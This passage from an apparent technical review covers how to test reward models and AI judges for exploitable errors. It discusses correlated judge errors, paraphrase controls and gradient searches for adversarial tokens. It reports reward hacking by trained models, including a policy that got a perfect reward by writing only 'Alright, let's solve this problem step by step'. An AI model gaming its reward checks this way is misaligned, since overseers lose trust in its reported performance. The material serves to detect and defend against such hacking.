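Comparing two outputs works much better, which is another reason to build tests from minimal pairs. But it also leads judges to report differences that don't matter. When the edit to an image was harmless, judges comparing on set criteria rated the two images equally good only 11–19% of the time. A developer should include some harmless pairs to measure how often the judge raises false alarms. Newer models may miss fewer errors, but Khan and colleagues found that general leaderboard rankings are a poor guide to how well a model judges, so a new judge needs its own test. They recommend human review for fine visual details.

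Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For each question, the correct answer was the most common choice among 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is $\bar\phi$, then $k$ judges are worth about

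$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent ones. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. This is the original source of the claim in Gupta and Joshi's survey that nine judges carry about two votes.

All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 questions, and that answer was wrong on 9% of them. Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, because their errors were almost as correlated as those of judges from the same company. Majority voting was 72.0% accurate, and the best single judge was 71.8% accurate.

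Part of the correlation may arise because Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree. But on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

These were text tasks, but there is some evidence that models share errors on images too. In *Whose Values Are Generated?* (2026), people and three multimodal models judged which of two images expressed a value more strongly. The models agreed with each other 74% of the time, and the people only 54%. Most people judged the two images about the same in 30 of the 60 pairs, while most of the models did so in only 5. So the models' agreement mostly showed that they shared a criterion that people didn't.

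It makes sense to combine different kinds of judge, such as an object detector, a multimodal model and a person. People should label a few hundred outputs first. The developer can then use those labels to measure how often each automatic judge is wrong and how often the judges are wrong on the same outputs. Three judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.4, for example, give about as much information as 1.7 independent ones.

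### Rewording the outputs

Some exploits depend on style. If rewording the output without changing its meaning removes a reward gain, the gain probably came from the wording.

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this on competition mathematics in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model with GRPO, using a reward model that scores the steps of a solution. On new problems, the average reward was 0.246 for the starting model and 0.641 for the trained one. When they reworded the trained model's solutions, its average reward fell to 0.472. Rewording therefore removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. This is the original source of the 43% in Gupta and Joshi's survey.

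The other 57% may not have been real improvement, because the trained model's accuracy never rose above about 4%. A reward gain that remains after rewording can still come from wrong reasoning that the verifier accepts.

Rewording can also lower the score of a good output, so the test needs a control. For ordinary solutions, Tiwari and colleagues found an average drop of only 0.02, though they used a larger version of the reward model and different problems. The control matters more with contrastive encoders, because harmless rewording can change their scores a lot. In an invented example, rewording lowers the starting captioner's average CLIP-S from 0.74 to 0.73 and the trained captioner's from 0.82 to 0.77. The gain from training shrinks from 0.08 to 0.04, so half of it depended on the wording.

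Rewording the text faithfully should remove much of the advantage of word lists and endings like "motion area", but not that of swapped colours and wrong numbers, because the rewording keeps them. For images, the developer can erase any printed text, as Lin and colleagues did in their study of CLIP, and score the picture again. If erasing the text lowers the score for a prompt about six turtles much more than erasing a similar area without text does, the generator probably gained reward by writing the number.

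### Reading the best outputs and searching for failures

Reading the highest-scoring outputs first is a quick way to find exploits. If 50 of 1,000 captions contain an exploit and those 50 score highest, someone who reads the top 50 will see all of them, whereas a random sample of 50 would contain two or three on average. Another useful check is to read the outputs whose scores rose most compared with the starting model's output for the same input.

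This would have exposed the problem at once in a second experiment by Tiwari and colleagues. The verifier was a reward model that identifies the first wrong step, and the average reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps. The model being trained had learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which contains no wrong step but also no mathematics.

Inherited errors don't collect at the top of the list, because the verifier doesn't reward them. Finding those requires the labelled test pairs.

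Wan and colleagues list three ways to test a verifier: comparing it with human labels, checking the policies trained against it, and searching for inputs it scores wrongly. Programs can do part of this search. For a captioner, a program could find the words that became much more common during training, delete each one from the captions that contain it, and measure the change in CLIP-S. This would quickly find filler like "area". For an image generator, a program could collect the images that CLIP scores highly but an object detector rejects.

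A stronger search uses the verifier's gradient. Tiwari and colleagues used this method to look for 100 tokens that would raise the reward when added to flawed solutions. With their smallest reward model, the tokens raised the average score on eight new solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. A similar search would work on CLIP, though it may find gibberish that no captioner would write.

Failing to find such tokens doesn't show that a verifier is safe. The reward model that looks for the first wrong step resisted the gradient search, but it was the one that gave a perfect score to the empty opening sentence.

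Language models can also search for suspicious behaviour. Gupta and Joshi describe an auditing agent that flagged all six hacked runs in a study of text models, without access to the judge that supplied the reward. In another study, a language model looked for reward hacking by coding agents, and its F1 score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 when it could compare ten attempts at once. F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect detector scores 1. For hacks that depended on the meaning of the code, the score was still between 0 and 0.4. A swapped colour in a fluent caption may be similarly hard to detect without the picture.

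A check early in training could miss an exploit that appears later. When researchers planted eight biases in a text judge, the models they trained exploited six of them, after 68 to 478 steps. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a verifier's errors on the policy's own outputs at both the start and the end of training.

### Which families researchers have measured

The experiments described so far cover only part of what this procedure would measure. The table shows which errors researchers counted before and after training against CLIP or a model built on it.

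| Family | Captioners | Image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Word order | Repetition and broken endings, but not who does what to whom | Positions, but not who does what to whom |
| Attribute binding | Human preferences, but no error rate | Colours of two objects |
| Number | Not measured | Counting |
| Negation | Not measured | Not measured |

The best figures come from Luo and colleagues' generator, but they didn't train a control on a different reward. They also didn't publish CLIP's scores for right and wrong pictures of the same prompt, so their data can't confirm that the remaining colour errors are inherited from CLIP. Flow-GRPO comes closer to a control, because Liu and colleagues trained the same generator with rewards from an object detector in one run and from PickScore in another.

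Existing benchmarks could fill some of the gaps. UniGenBench, which *Pref-GRPO* introduces, scores 27 categories separately, including quantity, colour and negation. It has 600 prompts with one to five checks each, an average of at most about 110 checks per category, which is well below the 300 in the sample-size example. Gemini 2.5 Pro marks the images, so a sample of its verdicts would also need human labels.

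Negation is the most important gap, and testing for it in generators would be fairly easy. A developer could give the starting model, the CLIP-trained model and a control the same 300 prompts of the form "a street with no cars", then check the images for the excluded object with an object detector. If the error rate is close to the 69% that Elfatairy and colleagues found for excluded colours, 300 images per model would be enough to measure the change to within about 7 percentage points.
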